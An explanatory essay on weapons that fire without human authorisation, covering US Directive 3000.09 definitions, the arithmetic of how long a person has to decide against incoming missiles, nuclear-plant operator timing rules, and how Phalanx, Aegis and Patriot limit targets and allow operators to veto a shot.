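# When an automated system may use force without human authorisation

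## What is removed when a weapon fires without human authorisation

Some weapons choose targets and fire at them without a person approving each shot. Most of those in regular service are guns and missile launchers that defend ships, bases and vehicles against incoming missiles, rockets and drones. A person switches the weapon to an automatic mode, then watches it and can order it to stop. Armed forces accept this because an attack can leave too little time for anyone to judge each incoming object, and because the weapon normally shoots at other machines. People disagree about what the person's approval was worth and where else it might be given up.

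Authorisation, activation and veto are distinct, and giving up one need not mean giving up the others. Authorisation is a person's approval of one particular use of force before it happens. Activation is the earlier act of switching a system into a mode in which it can fire by itself. A veto is a person's power to stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. A navy that lets a gun fire automatically has given up authorisation but kept activation, and usually a veto as well.

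### One engagement aboard a warship

An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target or group of targets. For example, a frigate on patrol might face an anti-ship missile flying towards it just above the waves. The missile comes over the horizon perhaps a minute or two before it would strike.

The ship's radar detects an object as a new echo. A computer then tracks it, joining successive echoes into a path that gives its speed, height and heading. The next step is to identify it. The object does not return the coded radio reply that friendly aircraft send, no airline route runs nearby, and it is flying too low and too fast for a helicopter. This evidence suggests a missile but does not prove it. Selection means choosing this track as the target from everything on the screen and matching it to a weapon. The responsible officer then authorises the shot, and the gun or launcher fires.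 Finally, the crew or the computer assesses the result by checking whether the track has vanished or broken up. If it has not, the sequence returns to selection for another attempt.

A computer can carry out all of these steps except authorisation, which by definition belongs to a person. In a semi-autonomous weapon, that person decides after identification and before firing. The computer may find the missile, track it, identify it and put it at the top of a list, but the weapon does not fire until an officer has chosen that track.

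In a supervised automatic weapon, the computer runs the whole sequence from detection to assessment. The officer switches on the automatic mode before the missile appears and can order the weapon to hold fire during the engagement. If the officer freezes, the weapon still fires, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon would not fire until the officer authorised it.

With a weapon that nobody supervises, the last human act is the launch. The usual example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks air-defence radars. According to Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2022), in autonomous mode it circles over an area for up to nine hours until it detects emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source and attacks. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons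 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security analysis of the American terminology, dates the design to the early 1990s. It also describes a newer weapon, the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous munition. The V2U can reportedly select and attack targets without a radio link to an operator, in which case nobody could veto the attack.

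### The American definitions

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, so most discussion borrows the American one, from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". It classes the supervised automatic weapon as a subtype, the "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system". This subtype must be designed so that operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon itself fails.

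A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". It may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects, time the shot and guide itself to the target in the final approach. A "specific target group" must be a particular set, such as one formation of enemy tanks. The Department of Defense rules out "a general class of targets or a specific type of target", so choosing a model of tank does not count as selecting a target.

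The definition of supervision depends heavily on the phrase about unacceptable damage, but the directive gives no number for how much damage is unacceptable. The closest it comes to an explanation is the entry for "unintended engagement", which covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Commanders and their lawyers have to work out the rest for each weapon.

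The word "before" is more demanding, because an off switch that the operator can reach only after the harm is done does not satisfy it. But the definition does not guarantee that the operator can prevent the first shot. A gun might fire one burst at the wrong object before the operator stops it from firing a second. That is probably tolerable if the object was a stray decoy. If it was a passenger aircraft, the first burst was already unacceptable, and the operator would have needed to veto it before the gun fired. Whether a weapon counts as supervised therefore depends partly on what else in the sky it might hit by mistake.

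Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how people choose to run it. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", meaning one who supervises. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, which Just Security cites, that the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. So a drone that could be an autonomous weapon is reportedly in use as a semi-autonomous one. The Pentagon's approval rules, however, apply the requirements for autonomous weapons to a weapon that has both modes.

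These definitions may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that.

### Where the human decision goes

Suppose the frigate's captain switches the ship's gun to automatic at six in the morning, and the missile appears at twenty to eight. The captain's decision covers that missile only because it covers every object that meets the engagement criteria. These criteria are the measurable features, such as speed, heading and position, that a tracked object must show before the weapon may fire. In the directive's terms, the captain has chosen a general class of targets, and nobody has judged this particular missile.

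When a weapon fires without human authorisation, no one who knows the particular case judges whether it should. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, coming home low and fast, could meet the criteria for firing. An officer who knew that the aircraft was due back damaged might recognise it, but the captain who activated the system at six o'clock could not have known. However, the captain had more time to think, was not under attack, and could consult other people and look at test results and the day's air traffic.

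American policy treats the earlier decision as an exercise of human judgement. The directive requires that every weapon allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that people must take part in deciding why, how, when and where the weapon is used, but need not control it manually. The primer also quotes a 2018 government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no fixed level that suits every context.

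This reading is reasonable for a gun that covers a few kilometres of empty sea for an hour or two. It becomes harder to defend as the time and area grow, because the person who switched the weapon on knew less about what it would meet. A captain may have a fair idea of everything that could fly at the ship in the next couple of hours, but someone who launches a Harpy has to trust that, for nine hours, any radar that matches its library will be worth destroying.

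Authorisation can weaken in the same way after launch, as in an example from Just Security. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that its reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. At launch this is a semi-autonomous attack, since an operator has selected a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not settle whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the drones cannot tell those tanks from others of the same model, they are in practice searching for a type of target, though the operator approved an attack only on one group and nobody has made a new decision. The directive says an operator cannot select a type of target.

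### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

Public debate about these weapons mostly uses a different set of terms. The Congressional Research Service matches them to the official classes by describing a semi-autonomous weapon as having a human "in the loop", a supervised automatic weapon as having a human "on the loop", and an unsupervised one as leaving the human "out of the loop". The terms do little harm when used strictly, but few people use them that way.

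Allen complained in 2022 that even senior American officers got the policy wrong. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy demanded "a human within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said something similar two months later about lethal effects on people. The policy contained neither requirement. CSIS pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the department's policy, and that the 2023 directive did not introduce it. Pelini's mistake had practical relevance because the policy expressly exempted some uses, including automatic defence against drones, from its extra senior review.

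Pelini's sentence also shows how the phrase slides. "At some point" could refer to an officer who approves each shot. It could as easily refer to one who watches and may interrupt, or to one who set the criteria that morning and went to breakfast. All of them are "within the decision cycle". An official who assures the public that a human remains in the loop may have any of these in mind, and the differences are large:

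| Weapon | Does a person approve the particular target? | Can a person stop the attack once it is under way? | What do people settle in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile that locks on after launch | Yes | Often not | Where and when its sensor switches on |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | No | Yes, if there is time | The engagement criteria and the period of automatic operation |
| Pressure-triggered landmine | No | No | The place and the weight that sets it off |

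Even approval in the strict sense can give humans little control. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI identifies and recommends targets, because this leaves less time for anyone to intervene. The warning concerns weapons that keep the authorisation step, so it gives reason to doubt that keeping the step is always the safe choice.

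### A missile, a landmine and a ship's gun

The crew of a lock-on-after-launch missile picks a target and fires before the missile's own sensor, the seeker, can see it. The missile flies to the target's expected position, where the seeker switches on and locks onto what it finds, without anyone approving the lock. The Department of Defense still classes the missile as semi-autonomous, on condition that the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will have only the selected targets in view. Whether the missile qualifies therefore depends on the surroundings. Against a lone warship in open water, the crew has in effect decided what the missile will hit. In a strait full of tankers, the seeker would determine which ship the missile hits, and it might not be the one the crew approved.

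A landmine's user has no control over it beyond the rules set in advance. Read literally, the definition of an autonomous weapon might cover mines, since an armed mine needs no further intervention to explode. Arguably, though, a mine does not select a target, because it explodes under whoever steps on it. The Pentagon avoids the argument by excluding mines from the directive. That exclusion only determines which rules apply, and a mine still plainly involves less human control than a ship's gun.

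The gun in automatic mode is classed as autonomous, yet its crew can still change their minds after activating it, which the minelayer cannot do after laying a mine and the missile's crew often cannot do after launch. The official labels can therefore mislead. An "autonomous" weapon may give people more moment-to-moment control over the outcome than a "semi-autonomous" one, provided the operator has time to act and some way of noticing that the engagement is a mistake.

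### How long such defences have been in service

The US Navy has had the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can run the sequence from detection to assessment by itself, in service since 1980. Such weapons do not need machine learning, because ordinary software can compare a track's speed and heading with fixed limits. In 2022 CSIS described missile defences as a category of autonomous weapon in "widespread and broadly accepted use by dozens of militaries". Long acceptance is some evidence that the arrangement is workable, but it is little evidence of how often the weapons err, since most of them spend most of their time in service without facing an attack.

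Whether a particular defensive weapon may fire without human authorisation therefore depends on the time available, the limits on its targets, its errors, and what the person giving approval would have added. If those reasons are good enough for a gun that shoots at missiles, do they also hold for other automated decisions that harm people or risk harming them? An implanted defibrillator has seconds to shock a patient's heart, and does so without a doctor's approval. When a welfare agency's computer stops somebody's payments, an official could usually have taken a day to read the file.

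## Working out whether a person has time to decide

The claim that nobody has time to authorise each shot can be tested with arithmetic. The time budget is the number of seconds between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a decision to fire can still stop it. If a person needs longer than that to identify the threat and decide, a weapon that waits for approval will fire too late.

### The calculation

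The budget comes from four quantities:

time budget = (detection range − last useful interception range) ÷ closing speed − system reaction time

The last useful interception range is the shortest distance at which destroying the missile still saves the ship, since wreckage from a missile hit any closer may strike the hull. The closing speed is how fast the distance between the missile and the ship shrinks. The system reaction time is the time needed to confirm the track, ready the weapon and fly the interceptor out to the missile, not counting the person's decision.

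For a low-flying missile, the horizon usually sets the detection range. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them, so a missile just above the waves stays hidden until it is fairly close. With the distance d in kilometres and the heights of the radar (h1) and the missile (h2) in metres, the formula is:

d = 4.12(√h1 + √h2)

A radar 20 m above the sea can detect a missile flying 5 m above it at a range of up to 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 27.6 km. The factor of 4.12 allows for the slight downward bending of radar waves in ordinary air. The missile covers that distance in about 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 31 seconds at 900 metres per second.

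The officer gets only part of this time. Suppose, for illustration, that the ship's interceptor missiles must destroy the target at least 2 km away and that the system needs 15 seconds for its work. The slower missile takes 85 seconds to fly the remaining 25.6 km, which leaves the officer 70 seconds. The faster one takes 28 seconds, which leaves 13. Tripling the speed cuts the officer's time by about four fifths, because the system still needs 15 seconds.

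The horizon is also a best case. Anderson (1993), in the US Navy study *Radar Detection of Low-Altitude Targets in a Maritime Environment*, modelled a radar about 24 m above the sea looking for a small target at 5 m. For those heights, the formula gives a horizon of roughly 29 km. The model predicted detection at only 13.5 km in a standard atmosphere, and at 7.5 km when a layer of humid air about 16 m deep lay on the water and bent the radar waves. Such layers are deeper than 8 m about 74% of the time worldwide. Trials off San Diego confirmed the effect, though the measured ranges did not always match the predictions. Anderson assumed a fairly weak radar, and a modern warship should do better. But with detection at 7.5 km, the time available against the slower missile falls from 70 seconds to about 3.

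A gun that reaches only 2 km has about 7 seconds to stop the slower missile and 2 seconds to stop the faster one. In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* (Lendon, CNN) reports that the missile came within a mile of the ship. The National (2024) estimated from the missile's likely speed that it could have been five seconds from impact.

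Those few seconds do not by themselves rule out authorisation, because the time available to decide starts at detection. An officer who has followed a missile for a minute could approve the gun's shot while the missile is still 10 km out, in case the interceptors miss. The gun has to fire without authorisation when the ship detects the missile late, or when the officer is busy with something else.

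### How long a crew takes

Commander Jeremy Robertson captained the destroyer USS Carney during the same campaign. His crew had to detect a missile, work out whether it was inbound and within reach of their weapons, and make sure that nobody was out on deck. Robertson said this took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" in all, as reported in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024).

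Seventy seconds is comfortably enough for that. With 13 seconds, only a quick crew would manage, and with 5, no crew would. Robertson's figure slightly overstates the time the crew needs, because it includes detection, which is partly the machine's work. But other crews might need longer, because the figure is a captain's recollection of a trained crew that had expected attack for months. It also concerns ballistic missiles, which climb high and are hard to mistake for anything else.

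Ambiguous objects take longer to identify. One naval officer interviewed for *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) said that a missile coming out of Yemen at missile speed is easy to recognise, whereas drones "just act like airplanes", which may be friendly. However, drones are also slow. Under the assumptions used above, a drone flying at 50 metres per second leaves more than eight minutes. An officer can do a good deal of checking in that time, so lack of time is a poor reason for giving up human authorisation against a single drone.

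### Ten missiles and one officer

A saturation attack, in which more threats arrive at once than the defenders can handle one by one, can leave a person too little time to decide even if no single missile is especially fast. Suppose ten missiles cross the horizon together at 300 metres per second, and one officer must approve each shot. Each decision takes 15 seconds, about the middle of Robertson's range. The officer finishes the fourth decision at 60 seconds and would finish the fifth at 75, after the 70-second budget has run out. Six of the ten missiles therefore get no decision in time, although the budget is more than four times what a single missile would need.

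The number of decisions an officer can make in time is the budget divided by the time per decision, rounded down:

| Time per decision | Decided in time, missiles at 300 m/s (70 s budget) | Decided in time, missiles at 900 m/s (13 s budget) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 15 seconds | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 20 seconds | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

This is probably too generous, because it assumes that the tenth decision takes no longer than the first. A former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that checking identities is hard with a couple of aircraft, harder with 15, and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones. Sailors or the radar may swap the labels of two objects, so the crew has to check them again. False echoes can look like an object approaching the ship at 780 knots (about 400 metres per second) before they vanish. The commander warned that crews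 delete these echoes so routinely that they could delete a real missile's track by mistake.

Three officers sharing the ten slower missiles could finish in 60 seconds, but they would have to agree on which track was which, and the commander described ships that already spent much of their effort on that. An officer could also approve the ten missiles as one group, which the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows. This would take perhaps 15 seconds instead of 150, but the officer would look less closely at each object and might approve an attack on a friendly aircraft that had strayed among the missiles.

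Many threats in one day do not necessarily amount to a saturation attack. Nieberg reported that the Carney faced 19 threats on one day in October 2023, and that in December the USS Laboon, with help from fighter aircraft, shot down 17 missiles and drones in ten hours. If the Laboon's targets had been evenly spaced, they would have arrived about 35 minutes apart, leaving ample time to approve each shot. Real attacks come in bunches, so anyone justifying automatic fire needs to know how many threats arrive within a single time budget. *US Navy and MDA Successfully Intercept Multiple Targets* (Wright, 2023) describes a test in which a destroyer engaged two ballistic missile targets and two cruise missile targets at the same time. The Navy counted the test among its largest of this kind, and it gives a guide to what one ship can handle.

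### How nuclear plants settle the question

Designers of nuclear power stations have the same problem on a longer timescale. They must decide whether the plant should respond automatically when a pipe breaks or a pump fails, or whether they can rely on an operator to respond. Regulators set the earliest time after an alarm at which a safety case may assume that the operator has acted.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that safety systems should start automatically for any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes of the operator being alerted. Engineers calculate the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state, and separately estimate how long operators need to notice the fault, diagnose it, plan a response and act. Unless the operators would finish before that moment, with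 a margin for uncertainty, the design cannot depend on them.

The 30 minutes is a design rule based on the premise that people make most mistakes just after an emergency begins, when alarms are sounding and they do not yet understand what is happening. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from measurements of how long operators take. The guidance allows shorter times for simple tasks. A crane driver, for instance, is already at the controls, gets a clear signal, and always responds the same way, by stopping the crane.

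Like the crane driver, an air-defence officer is on watch, expects trouble and can respond easily, in this case by pressing a button to fire. Unlike the crane driver, the officer must also work out whether the target is friendly. A saturation attack also creates conflicting demands, so it does not meet the guidance's condition that there be none.

American practice has been more detailed. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the figures from the 1994 edition of the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. For faults likely to occur at least once in ten years of a reactor's operation, the standard allowed 5 minutes for diagnosis, 1 minute to begin acting and 1 more for each control the operator had to work. Designers could therefore rely on a single action no sooner than 7 minutes after the alarm. The minimum was 14 minutes for less common faults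 and 26 for the rarest. The figures came from simulator data and were meant to cover 95% of operator responses. They were minimum times for designers to provide, not a basis for setting operator times in procedures or training, according to the edition's statement of purpose as reproduced in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec.

The longer allowance for rare events is relevant to warships, since most crews never face a real missile. But the evidence behind the figures was hard to check. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), an advisory committee to the commission recalled that it had advised against relying on the 1994 standard because the technical basis was not available for review. The American Nuclear Society reaffirmed its current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), in October 2024.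 This edition covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking time limits for manual actions.

The regulator has refused to accept a plant's poorly supported claim that its operators would be quick enough. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes the Salem plant in New Jersey, which changed its procedure for switching the source of emergency cooling water and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes to do it. Inspectors found too little evidence for this assumption in the worst case, when a particular valve failed to close. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the analysis had left out mistakes that operators could plausibly make. Timing a warship's crew only in drills where the radar works and every track is correctly labelled would leave a similar gap in the evidence.

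Nuclear regulators prefer automatic action partly because they expect it to fail less often. In 1982, NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, and trained operators about once in 100 during the first, stressful period. These figures were not measured, and they do not carry over directly to weapons. Shutting down a reactor unnecessarily is expensive but usually safe, while firing at the wrong aircraft may kill its crew. Navies therefore have grounds to keep a veto, whereas ONR's guidance says nuclear operators should not be able to switch off a safety system that is responding correctly.

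### Is the shortage of time a design choice?

Critics can object that the defender partly determines how much time a person has to decide. A navy that bought better sensors, arranged earlier warning or kept its ships further from danger would have more time, so it should not use a lack of time to justify giving up human authorisation. Nuclear engineers treat time as something they can design for. According to GlobalSpec, the 1994 standard also gave a basis for deciding when changes to a plant could remove the need for automatic action.

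The time gained from a better sensor depends on where the sensor is. Doubling the height of the example ship's radar, from 20 m to 40 m, extends the horizon to about 35 km and adds 25 seconds against the slower missile. Putting the radar in an aircraft at 3,000 m extends the horizon to about 235 km. If the radar is powerful enough to detect a small missile at that distance, the time available for decisions against the slower missile grows to more than 12 minutes, and one officer spending 15 seconds on each decision could approve about 50 shots. Against a missile travelling at 900 metres per second, the officer could still approve 16.

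Satellites could give even earlier warning. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *A Discussion On Missile Defense Transcript* (2025), Timothy McRae of the US Missile Defense Agency described a test in which a space sensor tracked a hypersonic target and passed the data to a warship. The ship's engagement was simulated, so the test showed that the data could reach the weapon in a usable form, but not that the ship could have hit the target.

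Moving a ship further from the launcher does not necessarily give a person more time to decide. A ship that relies on sensors on its own mast first detects a sea-skimming missile at the horizon, which is the same distance away whether the launcher is 50 km or 150 km from the ship. Extra distance helps if it puts the ship out of the missile's range or if another sensor detects the launch.

The navy replies that some missions have to take place close to the threat. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told CBS News, in *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*, that 15% of global trade passes through the Red Sea and that keeping it open was a core American commitment. Large shipping companies avoided the route, and sailing around Africa added up to a month and a million dollars in fuel to each round trip. A warship protecting the merchant ships that kept coming had to stay within reach of them.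 RUSI's *How US warships are shooting down Houthi drones in the Red Sea* (2023) notes that a Phalanx cannot protect merchant ships sailing miles away, so an escort depends mainly on its missiles. In a narrow strait, the launcher may also be closer than the radar horizon, and then even a perfect sensor cannot provide more warning than the missile's flight time.

The objection is strongest when a government is deciding what to buy and where to send it. If the navy leaves an available radar aircraft at home to save money, the resulting shortage of time is a weak justification for automatic fire. The objection is also strong for a fixed base, whose owners can put sensors well forward, and against slow drones. The reply is stronger once the ship is at sea, because its crew has to work with the sensors it has that day, and the former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that ships' systems regularly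 go down. It is also stronger when the attacker can send enough missiles to use up any time the defender has gained.

The time available to decide differs from one tracked target to the next, so neither side's argument has to apply to the whole ship. The same crew could require human authorisation before firing at a drone eight minutes away and let the gun fire by itself at a missile that appears seven seconds out.

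## Limiting what the weapon may attack and keeping a way to stop it

A crew that lets its gun fire automatically at a missile seven seconds away still has a good deal of control over what the gun hits. The crew chooses the mode, how long it stays on, which kinds of object count as targets and in which directions the weapon may fire. It may also be able to stop the weapon during the engagement. These controls differ considerably between the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system for warships and the Patriot missile system on land.

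### Phalanx

Phalanx is a 20 mm gun that carries its own search and tracking radars. The operator controls it from a panel in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which officers direct a battle. In manual mode the computer finds and tracks an object, classes it as a threat and recommends firing, but the operator has to fire the gun. In automatic mode the computer does all this and fires the gun itself, then checks whether it has destroyed the target. The Federation of American Scientists lists its targets as anti-ship missiles and fast, low-flying aircraft that have got through the ship's outer defences.

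Before the gun fires, the computer checks that the object is approaching, that it could still hit the ship, and that its speed falls between a minimum and a maximum. The gun has no friend-or-foe equipment of its own, so these checks do not distinguish a friendly aircraft from a hostile one. Once automatic mode is on, the operator's main control is to override the gun and break off the engagement. This control is crude, but the gun opens fire only within a few kilometres of the ship, which also limits the harm it can do.

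### Aegis

Aegis joins a ship's radar, computers and missile launchers into one system. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan said in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that the US Navy started the project because its older weapons could not cope with many cruise missiles attacking a group of ships at almost the same time. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis as a complete system "from detection to kill" that can follow more than 100 tracks.

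According to NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command for ships, operators usually select the weapon while the computer calculates when to fire and where the interceptor will meet its target. Crews can automate more of this by entering rules that the computer can apply, which the Navy calls doctrine. A rule might cover any track that approaches from the north below 100 metres, flies faster than 250 metres per second and gives no friendly reply. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification that does not mention Aegis in particular, describes people entering doctrine to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats.

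Under the most automatic setting, the ship fires at tracks that match the rules without waiting for human authorisation. The crew can write a rule for one direction and keep human authorisation for every other. An unsigned catalogue entry, Artificial Weapons' *AEGIS Combat System (AI)*, calls the setting Auto Special and describes it as engaging all detected threats, which is misleading if it suggests that the ship shoots at whatever its radar finds. During an engagement, the crew can cancel the rule or turn a key that cuts the firing circuit to the launchers.

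The rules are stored in the ship's computer, so anyone who inspected only the missile would miss them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that American policy should treat software that selects targets and directs weapons as a weapon system in its own right. The argument concerns newer software that commands drones, but it applies equally well to a warship of the 1980s.

### Patriot

Patriot protects troops and fixed sites on land, and its missiles reach much further than a gun. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an early manual, describes two engagement modes. In semiautomatic mode, the computer ranks the threats in a queue and an operator presses a button to engage each one. In automatic mode, the computer works through the queue itself, and it may move on to the next target if it cannot yet engage the one at the top. Two people watch the screens, one to start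 and monitor engagements and the other to make sure that the battery does not fire at friendly aircraft.

A separate setting determines whether the computer also identifies the aircraft, using a points system. A track gains points for meeting friendly criteria, such as keeping to an agreed corridor, and loses them for meeting hostile ones, which can include jamming the radar. The total determines whether the computer classifies the track as a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile. Commanders choose between sets of points for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same flight path could be classified differently under a different set. The Army preferred automatic identification because it was faster and more consistent. But a battery with both identification and firing on automatic could label a track hostile and fire at it without a person having made either judgement.

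A Patriot operator can override automatic mode and abort a missile in flight. Even so, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, complained in *Patriot Wars* that automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence what the computer does short of stopping it. The designers adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot has to work at lower altitudes, where airliners and returning fighters also fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode at all.

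### What each limit prevents and what it lets through

Engagement criteria work best when the threat moves in a way that nothing else does. A minimum speed keeps a gun from firing at gulls, fishing boats and most helicopters. It does not protect a friendly jet returning low and fast, and it lets through any attacker slower than the minimum. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, cite media reports that the Russian Pantsir struggled in Libya against small, slow drones. Lowering the minimum would let the gun engage more drones but also expose more harmless traffic to fire.

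A firing sector confines the weapon to the directions from which people expect an attack. This protects a friendly airfield behind the weapon but not a friendly aircraft in front of it, and an attacker who comes from another direction may get through. The Patriot manual warned of a similar risk in narrowing the area that the radar searches, because the battery might then detect targets late or not at all. Headquarters received an alert about the change, but its map still showed the original sector, so a busy officer there could have assumed that the battery was searching all of it.

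Friend-or-foe equipment identifies friendly aircraft by their coded radio replies. On Patriot, a valid encrypted reply marked the track as a "true friend" even if an operator had entered something else. This protects friendly aircraft whose equipment works, but one with a broken transponder or the wrong code cannot give a valid reply, so the equipment cannot tell it from an enemy. Airliners cannot give the encrypted reply either, and answer on a simpler civil mode. According to the manual, if a track the computer had marked hostile or unknown answered on that mode, an operator might have to correct the identification by hand. The codes also change over time. In 2017 DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, described new Patriot software that was partly meant to improve identification and to handle a newer signal called Mode 5.

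An air corridor protects pilots who know where it is and can reach it. A damaged aircraft may have to leave it, and an enemy who finds it gets the same presumption of being friendly. Every battery also needs the same map, or two of them may identify the same aircraft differently. Commanders combine corridors with a weapons control status, which sets how much evidence a crew needs before firing. Under "weapons hold" the crew fires only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight" it fires only at tracks it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything it has not identified as friendly. Moving from tight to free therefore puts every unidentified aircraft at risk, including an airliner with a faulty radio.

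A time limit gives conditions less time to change from those the commander expected when activating the weapon. Bode and Watts credit Maya Brehm, one of their readers, with raising a related concern about how many targets a system can engage before a person next intervenes. A captain could therefore limit the number of engagements as well as the time. Neither limit protects a friendly aircraft that arrives in the first minute, and an automatic mode that expires during an attack may leave the ship undefended.

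Restricting a weapon to materiel targets rules out attacks on a person on foot, but still allows attacks on crewed aircraft and boats. Later versions of Phalanx, which use a thermal camera to help find targets, can engage helicopters and small surface craft as well as missiles. The common defence that such guns only shoot at other machines has become less accurate as improvements have widened the range of targets they can engage.

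At sea, shells that miss fall into the water. On land, Phalanx can fire rounds that self-destruct in the air, according to British military doctrine quoted by Bode and Watts. These rounds reduce the danger to people under the line of fire, although fragments and the wreckage of the target still fall. They do not protect an aircraft that the gun has mistaken for a missile.

Hold-fire controls can apply to one target, one launcher or everything at once, and the broadest ones have serious side effects. A Patriot operator who switched off the radar destroyed every missile the battery had in flight, but also lost every track. Hawley describes a less drastic method from the 2003 Iraq war, when commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. One officer then ordered the launchers to ready, intending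 only to prepare, and this caused the system to fire automatically. Such a hold depends on everyone remembering that a battery in automatic mode can fire as soon as its launchers are ready.

Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when it loses contact with the people supervising it. Most unmanned systems depend on a continuous link and fail when jamming cuts it, according to CSIS. The Pentagon's directive bars semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting new targets for themselves when the link is lost. This prevents unapproved attacks, but it lets an enemy disarm the weapon by jamming it. Patriot was instead designed to keep fighting. Batteries that lost contact with headquarters exchanged tracks with one another and continued under their own operators. However, those operators no longer had the wider picture of who was flying where, which they would need to recognise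 a mistake.

### When a veto is real

An operator can veto a shot in practice only if the warning comes early enough for them to notice the track, judge it and act before the weapon fires. Pressing a hold-fire button takes about a second, but judging the track takes longer. The captain of the USS Carney put his crew's whole response to a missile at 9 to 20 seconds.

NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* gives distances for an older version of the gun. In automatic mode, the gun ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 metres and opens fire at about 3,600 metres. The table estimates how long an object takes to cover the 5,500 metres in between, and how much of that time the operator could give to each object if six arrived together.

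| Speed of the object | Time from ranking to firing | Time per track with six tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m/s, such as a jet returning slowly | 37 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 300 m/s | 18 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 6 seconds | 1 second |

An alert operator could probably stop the gun from firing at a lone jet. The operator might just have time to stop it from firing at a single object approaching at 300 metres per second, but would have almost no chance at 900. NAVSEA describes such guns as "created for automated responses that exceed human reaction times", which is hard to reconcile with the assurance that a person can step in. However, the crew is least likely to need the veto at the speeds where it fails, because very few friendly aircraft fly towards a warship at 900 metres per second. A slow friendly jet that appears among fast missiles is more worrying, because the operator has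 37 seconds to stop the gun from firing at it but may be watching the missiles during that time.

These figures are for the gun's own radar, and the operator may have more warning if the ship's main radar found the object earlier. The operator can also abort an interceptor missile after launch, unlike a shell. If the missile averages 1,000 metres per second and meets its target 30 km away, the operator has another 30 seconds to abort it.

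Even with enough time, a person who sees only a track that the computer has marked as hostile has no reason to object. The operator needs information that the computer lacks, such as a radio call from the pilot. A heavy attack can reduce the information available to the operator. When Patriot's headquarters computer ran out of room for tracks, it dropped the least threatening ones, which could include aircraft it had identified as friends. The most reliable veto is probably an early one. For example, an officer who learns that a damaged aircraft is returning can take the gun out of automatic mode before the aircraft appears.

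### Bode and Watts on the loss of control

Bode and Watts argue that the operators of air defences have lost meaningful control over particular decisions to fire. They catalogued 28 systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and examined four cases of systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. Their two rough indicators of automation are how quickly a system can go from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode, and how many targets it can track and engage at once. Many short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and the Pantsir, reportedly take about six seconds. The longer-range Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

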